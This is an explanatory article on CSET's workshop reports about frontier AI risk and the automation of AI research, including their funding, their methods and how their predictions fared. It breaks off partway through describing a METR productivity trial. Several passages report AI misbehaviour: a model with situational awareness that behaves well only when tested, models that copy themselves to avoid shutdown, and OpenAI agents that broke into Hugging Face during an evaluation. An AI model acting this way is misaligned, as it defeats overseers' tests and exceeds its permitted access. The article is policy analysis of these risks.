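# CSET's workshop reports on frontier AI risk and the automation of AI research, 2023–2026

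## CSET, its workshops and the ideas they discussed

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, DC, that studies what new technologies, above all artificial intelligence, mean for national and international security. Between 2023 and 2025, CSET brought together AI companies, government and outside experts several times to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI systems and what might happen once those systems do much of the work of building their successors. Most of the results are in two reports. *Skating to Where the Puck is Going* (Toner, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a roundtable that CSET hosted with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on the automation of AI research.

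### A security think tank and its main donor

Georgetown launched CSET in early 2019 inside its Walsh School of Foreign Service. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave it $55 million over five years. Georgetown said the grant made CSET the largest centre in the United States focused on AI and policy. Jason Matheny, the founding director, had earlier run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Helen Toner, who helped write every CSET report on these workshops, came to the centre from Open Philanthropy and had become its interim executive director by the time of the 2026 report.

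Toner told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with an interview podcast, that CSET is part of a university but its staff write for policymakers and do not pursue journal articles or tenure. They concentrate on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology, with support from a data science team and in-house translators. For one recent project, CSET went through almost 3,000 Chinese military tenders to see which companies and universities work with the armed forces on AI. The workshop reports, by contrast, rely mostly on what experts think and expect.

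Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for the grant in a public note, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It argued that national-security policymakers tend to focus on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms-race dynamics. It expected demands for government action on AI to grow and wanted good advisers in place first. It also worried that advice on such a speculative subject might come too early, that attention to AI and security might lead to premature regulation, and that the case for the grant relied heavily on Matheny. Matheny left for the White House in 2021, but Open Philanthropy gave another $38.9 million that August, on top of $8 million in January, bringing the three grants to about $102 million. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

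Critics have objected to that dependence on one donor. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which covered the think tanks that Open Philanthropy supports, including CSET, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a fellowship programme that its money helped start. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued there that the network's attention to catastrophe would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. She also feared that it would lead to licensing rules that entrench companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had financial links to Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy. Tessa Baker, for CSET, replied that the centre keeps "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers stress present harms. Open Philanthropy's spokesman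 said that many of its grantees do not share its worries about catastrophe, and he rejected the idea that profit was a motive. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* renewed the dispute. It reported that Matheny, after joining the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET on an arrangement that kept him on Georgetown's payroll at the government's expense. Buchanan answered that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and reported only to the president and senior White House staff. Nobody in these exchanges denies the funding, but there is much less evidence that it changed any particular conclusion. CSET's record on licensing suggests otherwise, since Toner and Fist's summary of its 2023 workshops on regulation put licences among the ideas that would be hard to implement at the time. The funder seems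 more likely to influence which questions get a workshop.

### How to read a workshop report

The two main documents are written accounts of what some or all members of a group took from a discussion, rather than studies in the usual sense. The July 2025 workshop was a closed-door meeting that lasted a day and a half, with participants from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Meeting in private helps people from companies speak freely about how their employers work, and Toner and colleagues (2026) rely on that. They write that private conversations, some of them at the workshop, confirmed that AI companies' heavy use of their own tools is real and not just marketing.

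Readers can check very little of the 2026 report, because it attributes most views to "some participants" or "several attendees". In one anecdote, a highly successful machine-learning researcher says that, on well-chosen tasks, AI models do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. The report doesn't name him or his employer, describe the tasks, or state how often he had to throw the result away. His remark is credible because he is in a position to know, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement.

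Fourteen people signed the 2026 report, and an asterisk marks six of them as workshop organisers or lead drafters. One of those six, Kendrea Beers, held a Horizon fellowship at CSET until October 2025. The signatories thank six other participants who contributed to the discussion but could not take part in the writing, including Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), probably the best-known case for expecting slow and manageable change. Two of the report's diagrams adapt his, but he did not have a signatory's say over the wording. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the much faster scenario *AI 2027* (2025), is a signatory.

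The arrangement was simpler in 2023, when every workshop participant became an author. *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), a news item from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, lists all ten. Three worked for CSET and three for Google DeepMind, the two hosts. The other four came from the laboratory itself, Microsoft, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

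Both reports use the phrase "broad consensus" as the writers' summary of a discussion, and neither gives a vote or a count. The report on the 2023 roundtable describes broad consensus that existing systems were only one step towards more capable ones within a few years. That was the view of ten people, three of whom worked for a company building such systems. The 2026 report describes broad consensus that scenarios of runaway AI progress are possible and warrant preparation now. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can agree that they are possible, as can someone who expects runaway progress within three years, and the report notes that participants differed widely on likelihood. Where the report uses "we should expect" or "we believe", the writers are giving their own judgement, which the participants did not necessarily share.

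CSET states that the themes of the 2023 report do not necessarily reflect the organisational views of Google DeepMind or CSET, and its *Summary of "Skating to Where the Puck is Going"* extends this caveat to the recommendations. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the report as either organisation's position on regulation. The roundtable was part of a larger Google DeepMind programme. The company's *The Changing Landscape of AI* counts nine such events in 2023, each with a civil-society partner and a written report. Toner and Fist say more bluntly that their own summary is neither a full readout nor a statement of other participants' views. Their post also discloses that Toner held an unpaid seat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit at the time. Disclaimers about whose views a report represents are routine for workshops, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) attached a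 similar one to its report on a workshop about AI and cyber risk.

### The terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Toner and Fist note that people use the phrase in two ways. Some mean models at or beyond the cutting edge, a category that moves as the field does. Others mean any model above some level of risk, a category that keeps growing because older models remain dangerous. Toner and Fist prefer the first definition for regulation because they worry about the uncertainty over what the next model will be able to do. A narrow system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fits neither definition well, though they think an advanced version could pose serious risks.

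The 2026 report defines *AI R&D* as the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, and *AI R&D automation* as any use of AI that speeds this work up. AI R&D includes collecting data, inventing training methods, building tools for models to use and designing better chips. Its automation ranges from a programmer accepting a coding assistant's suggestion to *full automation*, in which AI systems drive the entire process and a laboratory has no human researchers left. The report deliberately draws no clean line between AI that helps a researcher and AI that replaces one, on the grounds that real workflows mix the two. That seems reasonable, but it means the statement "AI R&D automation is under way" is true but not very informative without an account of how far the automation has gone.

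*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not want. Such goals might arise by accident in training, or a malicious actor might plant them. *Loss of control* means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. The strongest wording on it in the 2026 report comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others, who warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Misalignment need not lead to loss of control. If the system is weak, its operators notice and switch it off. The danger grows when the system is capable and few people are watching. Automating AI R&D adds to this danger because humans are likely to review less of the research as AI systems do more of it.

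An *intelligence explosion* is very rapid, compounding growth in AI capability that comes from AI improving AI. In the scenario Toner and colleagues (2026) describe, AI systems take on a rising share of research tasks, then tasks that only humans could do before, and eventually the whole pipeline. If no lasting bottleneck appears, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Most of the argument depends on that condition. A company could automate a great deal of its research and see no explosion, because some slow task that AI cannot do still limits overall progress. An explosion is also conceivable with people still in charge, though they would have much less time to notice and correct mistakes.

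### From Good's paper to the software intelligence explosion

The idea dates to 1964, when I. J. Good, a mathematician and early computer scientist who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion and leave human minds far behind. He reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, came out in 1966. The argument stayed this general for decades because nobody had a machine it might apply to.

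In March 2025, the research non-profit Forethought published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion a more exact form. Good began with a machine that already outclasses people, but Eth and Davidson begin with less capable AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. They ask whether better software alone could keep AI improving AI without matching growth in computer chips.

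Davidson's main argument for taking this seriously is that AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. In *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, he suggests that fewer than 100 people may be behind today's biggest innovations. Once AI systems match them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training-data company Mechanize, responds that automating research would not by itself produce enormous progress, because testing ideas takes computing power. Davidson accepts that this is the strongest objection to his view, but replies that capable systems might get more out of the same hardware through more efficient experiments or better training methods.

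AI companies had discussed the idea before the CSET workshop. In its first Preparedness Framework, the 2023 document on how it would assess risks from new models, OpenAI warned of a system that improves itself and so becomes able to improve itself further.

### The convenings and documents in order

- July 2023: CSET and Google DeepMind hold a virtual roundtable on the risks of frontier AI. The report, *Skating to Where the Puck is Going*, is out by early November.
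- Summer 2023: CSET and the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, run a series of workshops on how to regulate frontier AI, which Toner and Fist summarise in a blog post.
- July 2025: CSET holds its closed workshop on AI R&D automation.
- November 2025: Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, who hold opposed views of AI's future, publish an essay on their points of agreement in *Asterisk* magazine. It grew out of discussions at the workshop.
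- January 2026: CSET publishes *When AI Builds AI*, the report of the July 2025 workshop.

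## The 2023 convenings: a roundtable with Google DeepMind and workshops on regulation

CSET and Google DeepMind held their roundtable online in July 2023, about eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wanted to narrow the gap between public discussion of AI and what frontier researchers were building. According to Google DeepMind's *Pathways & Ideas*, part of the company's write-up of its roundtable series, participants complained that most debates about the future of AI focus on current chatbots and give little sense of what might come next. The title of the 23-page report, *Skating to Where the Puck is Going*, makes the same point with a line from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky.

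### A developer as co-host

The CSET event was the only one in the series that dealt mainly with the dangers of the most advanced models. Google DeepMind lists the others under subjects such as food security, data governance, lifelong learning and jobs for people with disabilities, and one was an exhibition that design students built. Google DeepMind's *Genesis of the Project* explains that policymakers often ask the company what to consider as they draft policies, and that it hoped the series would help them shape AI regulation.

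Google DeepMind, which expected regulation, helped design a discussion of how governments should regulate it and supplied some of the content. Google DeepMind's *Opportunities & Risks* credits the report's central list, of five ways AI systems were growing more capable, to material that Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind presented on the day. Google DeepMind's *Conclusion* thanks Lucy Lim, another participant from the company, for editorial help with its own synthesis, which quotes the CSET report. Counting Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, four of the ten participants worked for large AI companies. Nobody from a regulator or a legislature took part. The closest was Court Corley, chief scientist for AI at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which belongs to the US Department of Energy.

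The arrangement let outsiders hear from someone at a leading laboratory about its work, which they had few other ways to learn about in 2023. It also makes the conclusions harder to interpret. Several participants thought the status quo might place too much of the responsibility for managing risk on industry. A company could welcome that view because it wants capable public oversight, or because it would like to carry less of the burden. Not all of the proposals that followed favour the developer. CSET wrote in the executive summary that governments need enough technical expertise to support independent audits, including the ability to describe and carry out tests themselves, even if they use outside auditors.

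CSET's summaries omit the options that would have burdened developers most, such as licences or limits on training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from the same month, had discussed licensing for frontier models. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was one of its six lead authors and took part in the roundtable. There is no sign that Google DeepMind excluded the subject. In *What We Learned*, the company explains that it prepared the reading for each event with its partner and tried not to steer the conversation, but concedes that the reading influenced how people framed the issues. Readers can reasonably trust the report on what developers were building, but have less reason to treat its list of policy options as complete.

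### Five ways in which language models were growing

CSET described five extensions of existing systems, all of which developers were already pursuing in 2023.

- *Multimodality*: a system takes in or produces more than one type of data, such as text, images, audio and video.
- *Tool use*: a model acts on things outside itself, for instance through internet plug-ins or by operating a website as a person would.
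- *Deeper reasoning and planning*: a model works through problems that take many steps.
- *Larger and more capable memory*: a model can hold more information and return to it later.
- *Interaction between AI systems*: models exchange information and act on what other models produce.

The sources disagree about the last item. CSET's executive summary describes AI systems interacting with each other, but Google DeepMind's version describes them interacting with users. Chatbots already interact with users, so CSET's version is the stronger prediction, and the one that events have since tested.

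Some participants considered tool use the most concerning of the five in the near term, because it allows so many high-stakes actions with unpredictable results. A language model that only writes text can harm someone only through a person who reads the text and acts on it, but a model that can operate websites can do harm directly. PNNL adds that a system with access to the open internet is also easier to attack or exploit.

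The extensions matter more together than separately. In a passage that Google DeepMind quotes, the report describes a model whose context window, the amount of text it can process at once, is too short for it to plan and run a mass spear-phishing campaign (deceptive messages tailored to each victim). Someone who tested the model alone would conclude that it could not run such a campaign. But with tools and memory, it could use outside software and save files to consult later. A company that adds such extensions after testing a model can therefore make it more dangerous without changing the model itself.

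### Dangerous capabilities and the limits of testing for them

By mid-2023, AI companies had begun to run dangerous-capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do a specific harmful thing. CSET's summary lists the abilities these tests looked for:

- *autonomous replication*, meaning that a model can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges;
- knowledge about making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
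- offensive cyber operations;
- manipulating, persuading or deceiving people;
- advanced cognitive abilities such as long-term planning and correcting one's own errors;
- *situational awareness*, meaning that a model understands facts about its own development, testing and deployment.

Planning appears both on this list and among the five extensions. Developers were trying to give models an ability that they were also testing for as a danger. They had good commercial reasons, because a system that cannot plan or correct its mistakes is not much use for long tasks. This makes the category harder to regulate than weapons knowledge, which a company can try to remove or block with little effect on most customers.

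The participants supported evaluations but warned against relying on them. An evaluation usually targets one particular risk, so it can miss a worrying ability that nobody thought to test. It can also raise a false alarm, since a model's instructions for a chemical weapon may do no harm if the state strictly controls the ingredients. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, later made the same point about uranium enrichment, which a model may explain without supplying centrifuges or fissile material. The spear-phishing case shows the opposite error, in which a model that looks weak turns out to be dangerous with the right equipment around it. CSET therefore called evaluations a productive first step that could, at best, give an early indication of some risks and trigger mandatory reporting.

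In its synthesis of the whole series, Google DeepMind draws a useful distinction between when a capability first appears and when it causes significant harm, and argues that policy responses depend more on the second. That is sensible if the two are far apart, but if they are close together, a government that waits for evidence of harm has no time left to respond. Participants in the CSET roundtable seem to have had this in mind. They admitted that their concerns were speculative, since researchers had seen the abilities only in primitive forms, but held that it would be irresponsible to wait for definite proof when the possible harm was so severe.

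### What governments and companies could do

The report sorts policy options into three groups. *Creating visibility and understanding* means that governments encourage or require companies to test their systems and report dangerous capabilities and evidence of real-world threats. *Defining best practices* means standardising how companies test and evaluate their systems. *Incentivising and enforcing certain behaviours* covers government procurement rules, industry certification for frontier systems and lower liability for companies that disclose problems responsibly.

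Much of this depends on the government knowing what to ask. Expertise was the first of two recommendations in CSET's short summary, which argued that the concentration of expertise in the private sector hinders meaningful oversight. CSET also wanted to bring AI specialists together with experts on particular threats, because a good test of whether a model helps to build a weapon requires someone who understands weapons. Government is better suited to that work than an AI company, which has no reason to employ many such experts.

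The short summary also proposes that policymakers and developers consider crisis-management plans for AI accidents, and that developers set clear protocols for alerting the authorities and other AI developers when they find a concerning capability or threat. It doesn't describe what a crisis-management plan would contain. Such a plan would presumably have to specify who can order a company to take a model offline and whom the company must call first.

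The participants looked to cybersecurity for a model of how such reporting could work. PNNL compares their idea to the US government's vulnerabilities equities process, which it says gives companies an incentive to disclose software flaws without liability. But US agencies use that process mainly to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw the government has found or keep it secret for intelligence and law enforcement. What PNNL describes is closer to a safe harbour, where a company that reports a problem in good faith escapes some of the legal consequences. A safe harbour makes sense here, since a company that fears a lawsuit will be tempted not to look for problems in the first place.

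PNNL acknowledges that the comparison fails on patching, because nobody knows how to patch an AI system in a similar way. The vendor of ordinary software can usually find the faulty code, correct it and send the correction to customers. CSET had studied the difference a year earlier, at a July 2022 workshop with the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, and wrote up the results in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *Why your current cybersecurity policies won’t cover you for AI* that an AI vulnerability generally comes from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, so a company may have to retrain the model, often after taking it out of service.

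A further difficulty, which PNNL does not raise, is that removing a dangerous capability, unlike fixing a software flaw, may mean losing a skill that customers pay for, such as finding bugs. Disclosing the capability also shows rival developers that it is possible, which helps them defend against it but may prompt them to build it.

Both parts of the idea are still under discussion. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, has used the history of vulnerability disclosure to argue for public rules on who gets early access to advanced models. It describes early disclosure as chaotic, with researchers publishing flaws immediately and some vendors denying them. In *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?*, Tews (2026) treats it as an open question whether companies should keep liability protection when they share information about cyber threats. She also points out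 that AI can now find and exploit flaws faster than companies can patch them, which strains the disclosure system that the 2023 participants hoped to copy.

### Self-improvement, misalignment and loss of control

CSET's two summaries, and the passages that Google DeepMind quotes from the full report, never use the terms self-improvement, misalignment, loss of control or intelligence explosion. This assessment is based on those texts. Some of the capabilities they list come close to these ideas. Participants strongly encouraged policymakers to watch for systems that could recreate themselves without human oversight, and a system that can copy itself and acquire resources would be hard to switch off. But an intelligence explosion requires each system to build a better one, not just copy itself. Neither list includes an AI system that does AI research.

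Of the abilities in the summaries, situational awareness is the most closely related to misalignment. People who worry about misaligned AI care about it because a model that knows it is being tested could behave well just for the test. The summaries treat it as one ability among several. They focus on what a model could do and give little attention to what it might be disposed to do unprompted.

Others did address these risks in 2023. The chairs' notes in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) record that the British government held a roundtable on loss of control at Bletchley Park that autumn, and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published before the end of the year, warned about self-improving systems. In 2024, a group of scientists including Turing Award winners proposed a red line that no AI system should improve itself or others without explicit human approval and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations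 for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) starts from that proposal. By August 2025, the term "loss of control" was appearing in routine company documents. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists it as one of two main categories of risk, beside malicious use.

The audience may be part of the explanation. In September 2023, Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned policymakers that theories of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, rest on several questionable assumptions, and that chasing them could divert resources from more certain problems. A report about capabilities that researchers had already glimpsed was much easier to defend to such readers. But the report gave them no way to think about AI systems speeding up AI development, which CSET took up only at its July 2025 workshop.

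The summaries record almost no disagreement. "Several participants" thought industry carried too much responsibility, and "some" were most worried about tool use, but the summaries don't attribute a contrary position to anyone. All ten participants became authors, so they may have mostly agreed or settled on wording everyone could accept. Google DeepMind said of the series in general that people sometimes found it easier to agree about existing issues than about how to handle possible futures.

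### The summer workshops on regulation

The workshops that CSET ran that summer with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) were narrower than the roundtable and focused on how a law would work in practice. Participants came from academia, civil society and industry, and included both supporters and sceptics of regulating frontier AI. Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI served as technical contributors. CNAS (2023) had already recommended in July that the government develop technical thresholds to identify highly capable models that could threaten public safety, and had named dual-use science, cyber operations and deception as the likely areas of risk.

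Toner and Fist report that the discussions focused on how a regulation should define frontier AI and what it should require of developers, now and later. The definition proved difficult. *Frontier AI Regulation* had defined frontier models by the danger they might pose, which matches the reason for regulating them, but nobody can tell whether a model meets this definition until someone has tested it, and the tests were immature.

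One way around this is to regulate by *training compute*, the amount of computation used to build a model. For a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability. It is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a high threshold automatically spares small companies.

Toner and Fist still doubt that a compute threshold would be enough over the long term. New methods may use less compute or use it differently. Strict rules above the threshold would also give companies a reason to account for compute creatively to stay below it. They compare this with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. The workshops considered extra criteria, such as benchmark scores, the money or energy spent on development,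 and how widely society uses the model. A regulator could set a very high compute threshold and use these criteria to cover more models. Or it could cover many models and let companies earn an exemption, much as American copyright law protects online platforms that take down infringing material when notified.

On requirements, the participants found three constraints:

- Frontier AI had no mature best practices in risk management that a law could make compulsory.
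- Government agencies lacked people who understood AI, and frontier AI in particular.
- A heavy burden might drive developers to build systems that fell outside the rules.

One or more of these counted against licences and against rules on security, testing for dangerous capabilities, and the safety measures a risky release would need. Toner and Fist therefore recommended starting with visibility, through something like the registry of large models that a Carnegie Endowment commentary had proposed. Developers would have to register a model before anyone could legally use, sell or buy it. They would tell the regulator how much compute the model required, how it was built, what data it used, how it performed on tests (including those for dangerous capabilities), and how they managed risk and security. The regulator would decide what to publish, because full disclosure could expose trade secrets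 or weaken a company's defences.

The registry was also meant to address the second constraint, regulators' inexperience. A small office that handles registrations gains staff and knowledge, and could later grow into a body able to enforce stricter rules. This argument is persuasive, but it depends on risks developing slowly enough for the office to grow. Later transparency laws similarly start by requiring developers to report.

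The workshops ranked the other requirements roughly by readiness. Security was closest, because existing standards for software and information security would apply to protecting models from theft. Mandatory assessments before release had to wait because experts had not agreed on which tests to run. Until then, developers could report the tests they were already doing, and the government could build its own expertise so that companies were not "grading their own homework". Toner and Fist also suggest a lighter role for firms that run large data centres, which could check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute, as banks do with theirs, and ask how they plan to use it. Stricter rules might push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips that regulators would find harder to track.

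They end by cautioning that frontier regulation would cover only a small fraction of AI's problems. Discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly come from less advanced systems, and a government that focused only on frontier systems would neglect them.

From September 2023, companies began to publish policies on how they would test for severe risks and respond to them, addressing some matters that the workshops had judged it too early to regulate by law. Toner and Fist already mention these policies as a framework that might evolve into regulation. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies committed to such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. METR, which took part in the July roundtable under its earlier name, ARC Evals, counted twelve of the twenty that had published one. Practice was still immature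 in February 2026, when *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) described what remained unsolved.

### The five expectations by late 2026

All five extensions have arrived, though memory less clearly than the rest. In March 2025, Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro as a multimodal model that could work with text, images, audio and video. That May, Toner treated multimodality as a continuing source of progress in a talk summarised in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025).

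Developers now train models to use tools, whereas in 2023 they mostly added tool use after training. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) lists tool use among the tasks on which the company trained the model after the initial stage. Reasoning is now standard, and customers can switch it off in the same model when they want a faster answer.

A better measure of reasoning and planning is whether models can complete real work. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier developers, tracks scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. The best score rose from roughly 60% at the start of 2025 to around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic later reported 93% for its Mythos model. These scores probably overstate the models' ability somewhat, because OpenAI found in February 2026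 that some of the problems had leaked into training data and that many of the tests were faulty. Still, the Forum describes models finding and repairing a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, during a US defence research competition in 2024, so offensive cyber ability has moved well beyond the primitive forms of 2023.

Of the five expectations, the one about memory has the weakest record. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations, a larger memory than the 2023 product had. But a month later, Toner still counted memory among the main limits on current models. The expectation that memory would improve was right, but it was less informative about how soon memory would stop being a constraint.

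The most dramatic case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The 2023 summary had listed offensive cyber operations and interaction between AI systems as separate items, but this attack involved both because the agents acted together. CSET lists a *New York Times* interview in which Toner discussed recent incidents of AI systems hacking, deceiving people and coordinating.

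Botvinick was describing what laboratories were already working on, so the list's success shows how much a developer can tell outsiders about the next two or three years. It is weaker evidence that the roundtable could foresee anything its members were not already building. The expectation about interacting systems deserves more credit than the others, because there was much less sign of such systems in 2023.

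The attack also exposed a gap in the remedies. It took place during an evaluation, which the participants had hoped would give early warning. In 2023, Toner and Fist had discussed mandatory assessments that a company would complete before deploying a model. Toner has since argued in *Fortune*, in an article listed on CSET's *AI Governance* page, that oversight must go beyond pre-release testing and cover the advanced systems that companies use internally. The registry might have come closer to this, since it would have required developers to report on planned systems as well as finished ones.

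## The July 2025 workshop and the risks it described

By the summer of 2025, researchers at the leading AI companies routinely used AI models to help build the next ones. Toner and colleagues report that some observers saw this as the first stage of the feedback loop I. J. Good had written about, while others saw only a better tool, like a spreadsheet replacing paper. CSET held its workshop to examine both views. Participants discussed how AI can contribute to AI research, where that might lead, which signs would distinguish one path from another, and what governments might do. The organisers also wanted to bring the subject to a wider audience. People inside frontier companies commonly believed that automating AI research could have enormous consequences, but the idea was almost unknown in many other circles.

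Helen Toner had laid out the same disagreement in her talk that May, which she published in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, on 30 June 2025. The talk covered three debates, one of them about how much AI can improve AI. Her examples of progress included AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to search for better algorithms. It had made the training of a Gemini model about 1% faster, a significant saving when training costs hundreds of millions of dollars. She also cited informal conversations in which junior AI researchers and engineers reported productivity gains of 10 to 150%, and senior ones 2 to 30%. On the other side, she noted that AI tools make mistakes that people have to find, that they may lack judgement about which research is worth doing, and that some lessons may come only from using a system in a real organisation. She called it a wait-and-see situation.

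Toner also told her audience that she would not discuss when human-level AI might arrive or how likely catastrophe is, because she found neither debate productive. The workshop report gives no date or probability of its own either, which matters most in its passages on loss of control.

### Who wrote the report, and whether they leaned one way

The fourteen signatories came from several kinds of institution:

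- *CSET*: Toner, Beers, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Evelyn Yee.
- *Other think tanks and non-profits*: Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project.
- *Government research*: Kathleen Fisher, who had run an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and was about to lead ARIA, its British counterpart.
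- *Industry*: Stephanie Ballard of Microsoft.
- *Others*: Keller Scholl, a doctoral candidate at the RAND Graduate School, and two researchers whom the report lists without an employer, Samuel Albanie and Ashwin Acharya.

Besides Kapoor, the acknowledgements thank Daniel Freeman, Jessica Ji, Jonas Sandbrink, Nicholas Carlini and Tammy Masterson. They list no affiliations, though Ji co-wrote the 2023 roundtable report.

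The report may lean toward concern about rapid automation. In *AI 2027*, which Larsen helped write, automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, and Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, works on keeping control of AI systems that might be misaligned. Kapoor did not sign the report. The risks it describes all come from automation going fast or far. It spends much less space on the risk that governments prepare for an intelligence explosion that never happens, though it does warn that rigid disclosure laws could backfire.

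Neither Larsen nor Greenblatt was among the six organisers and lead drafters, four of whom worked at CSET. Newman was, and the report cites Newman's essay *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* in support of the slower view. Toner told 80,000 Hours that CSET tries to be independent and is "not coming in with an agenda". On the whole, the forecasting sections treat the two camps evenly. Any lean is in the choice of subject and the judgement that preparation should start now. It would be useful to know whether Kapoor accepted the wording of that judgement.

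### What AI was doing in AI research by mid-2025

Measuring how far automation has gone requires a list of what AI researchers do, and Toner and colleagues admit that no widely accepted list exists. They start from the two main jobs at frontier companies. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, choose between ideas and decide who gets computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, make programs more efficient and assemble data. The two jobs overlap, and companies also need people to raise money, hire staff and run data centres. AI provided the most value in engineering tasks, especially coding.

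The report takes a finer breakdown of research work from *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), an Epoch AI study funded by the UK AI Safety Institute. Owen interviewed eight researchers and sorted their work into six activities: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Toner and colleagues class the first two as scientist-style and the next two as engineer-style. This doesn't quite fit their own list, which assigns interpreting unexpected results to scientists. Someone who counts all analysis as engineering will overestimate how close AI is to automating research.

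All eight of Owen's interviewees expected engineering to drive automation over the following five years. They said that forming hypotheses is vital but quick, and that coding and debugging take up their time. They disagreed widely on pace. Two expected AI agents to run whole experiments from a plain-language description within five years, while two others expected only a modest effect on research. One thought a productivity gain of 20 to 50% was an extremely optimistic upper limit. Eight people cannot represent a field, but their agreement about engineering matches what CSET heard a year later.

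The workshop's own evidence was mostly anecdotal. Besides the researcher who reported saving hours on well-chosen tasks, an employee of a frontier AI company described using internal AI tools to make around a thousand new *reinforcement learning environments*, simulated settings where a model practises a task and receives rewards for success. This was far more than he could have made by himself. His anecdote is the more interesting of the two because the environments were for training future models, so the work of one AI system was being used directly to develop the next. A count is also harder to misjudge than a feeling of having saved time, but this one doesn't show how good the environments were or whether models trained on them improved.

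A less visible use is *LLM-as-a-judge*, in which a large language model evaluates the output of AI systems, a task people once did. Companies use it on a massive scale to filter training data, to grade solutions to problems and in safety training. The report also quotes an Anthropic publication about the company's own product, Claude Code, which describes security engineers giving the tool error logs and solving problems three times as fast as they did with 10 to 15 minutes of manual scanning.

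Toner and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of productivity gains across the wider economy is mixed, but argue that AI companies have two advantages. Their staff know the models' strengths and weaknesses, so they can pick suitable tasks. They also know AI research better than any other kind of work, so they tend to build models that are good at it. These are plausible reasons to expect larger gains at AI companies, but they are not measurements of those gains.

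### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

The best measurement available to the workshop's writers showed the opposite of what most people expected. In July 2025, METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), a randomised trial of 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large, mature open-source projects. On average, the projects had more than a million lines of code and the programmers had worked on them for five years.

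Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour and had them record their screens. They completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each.

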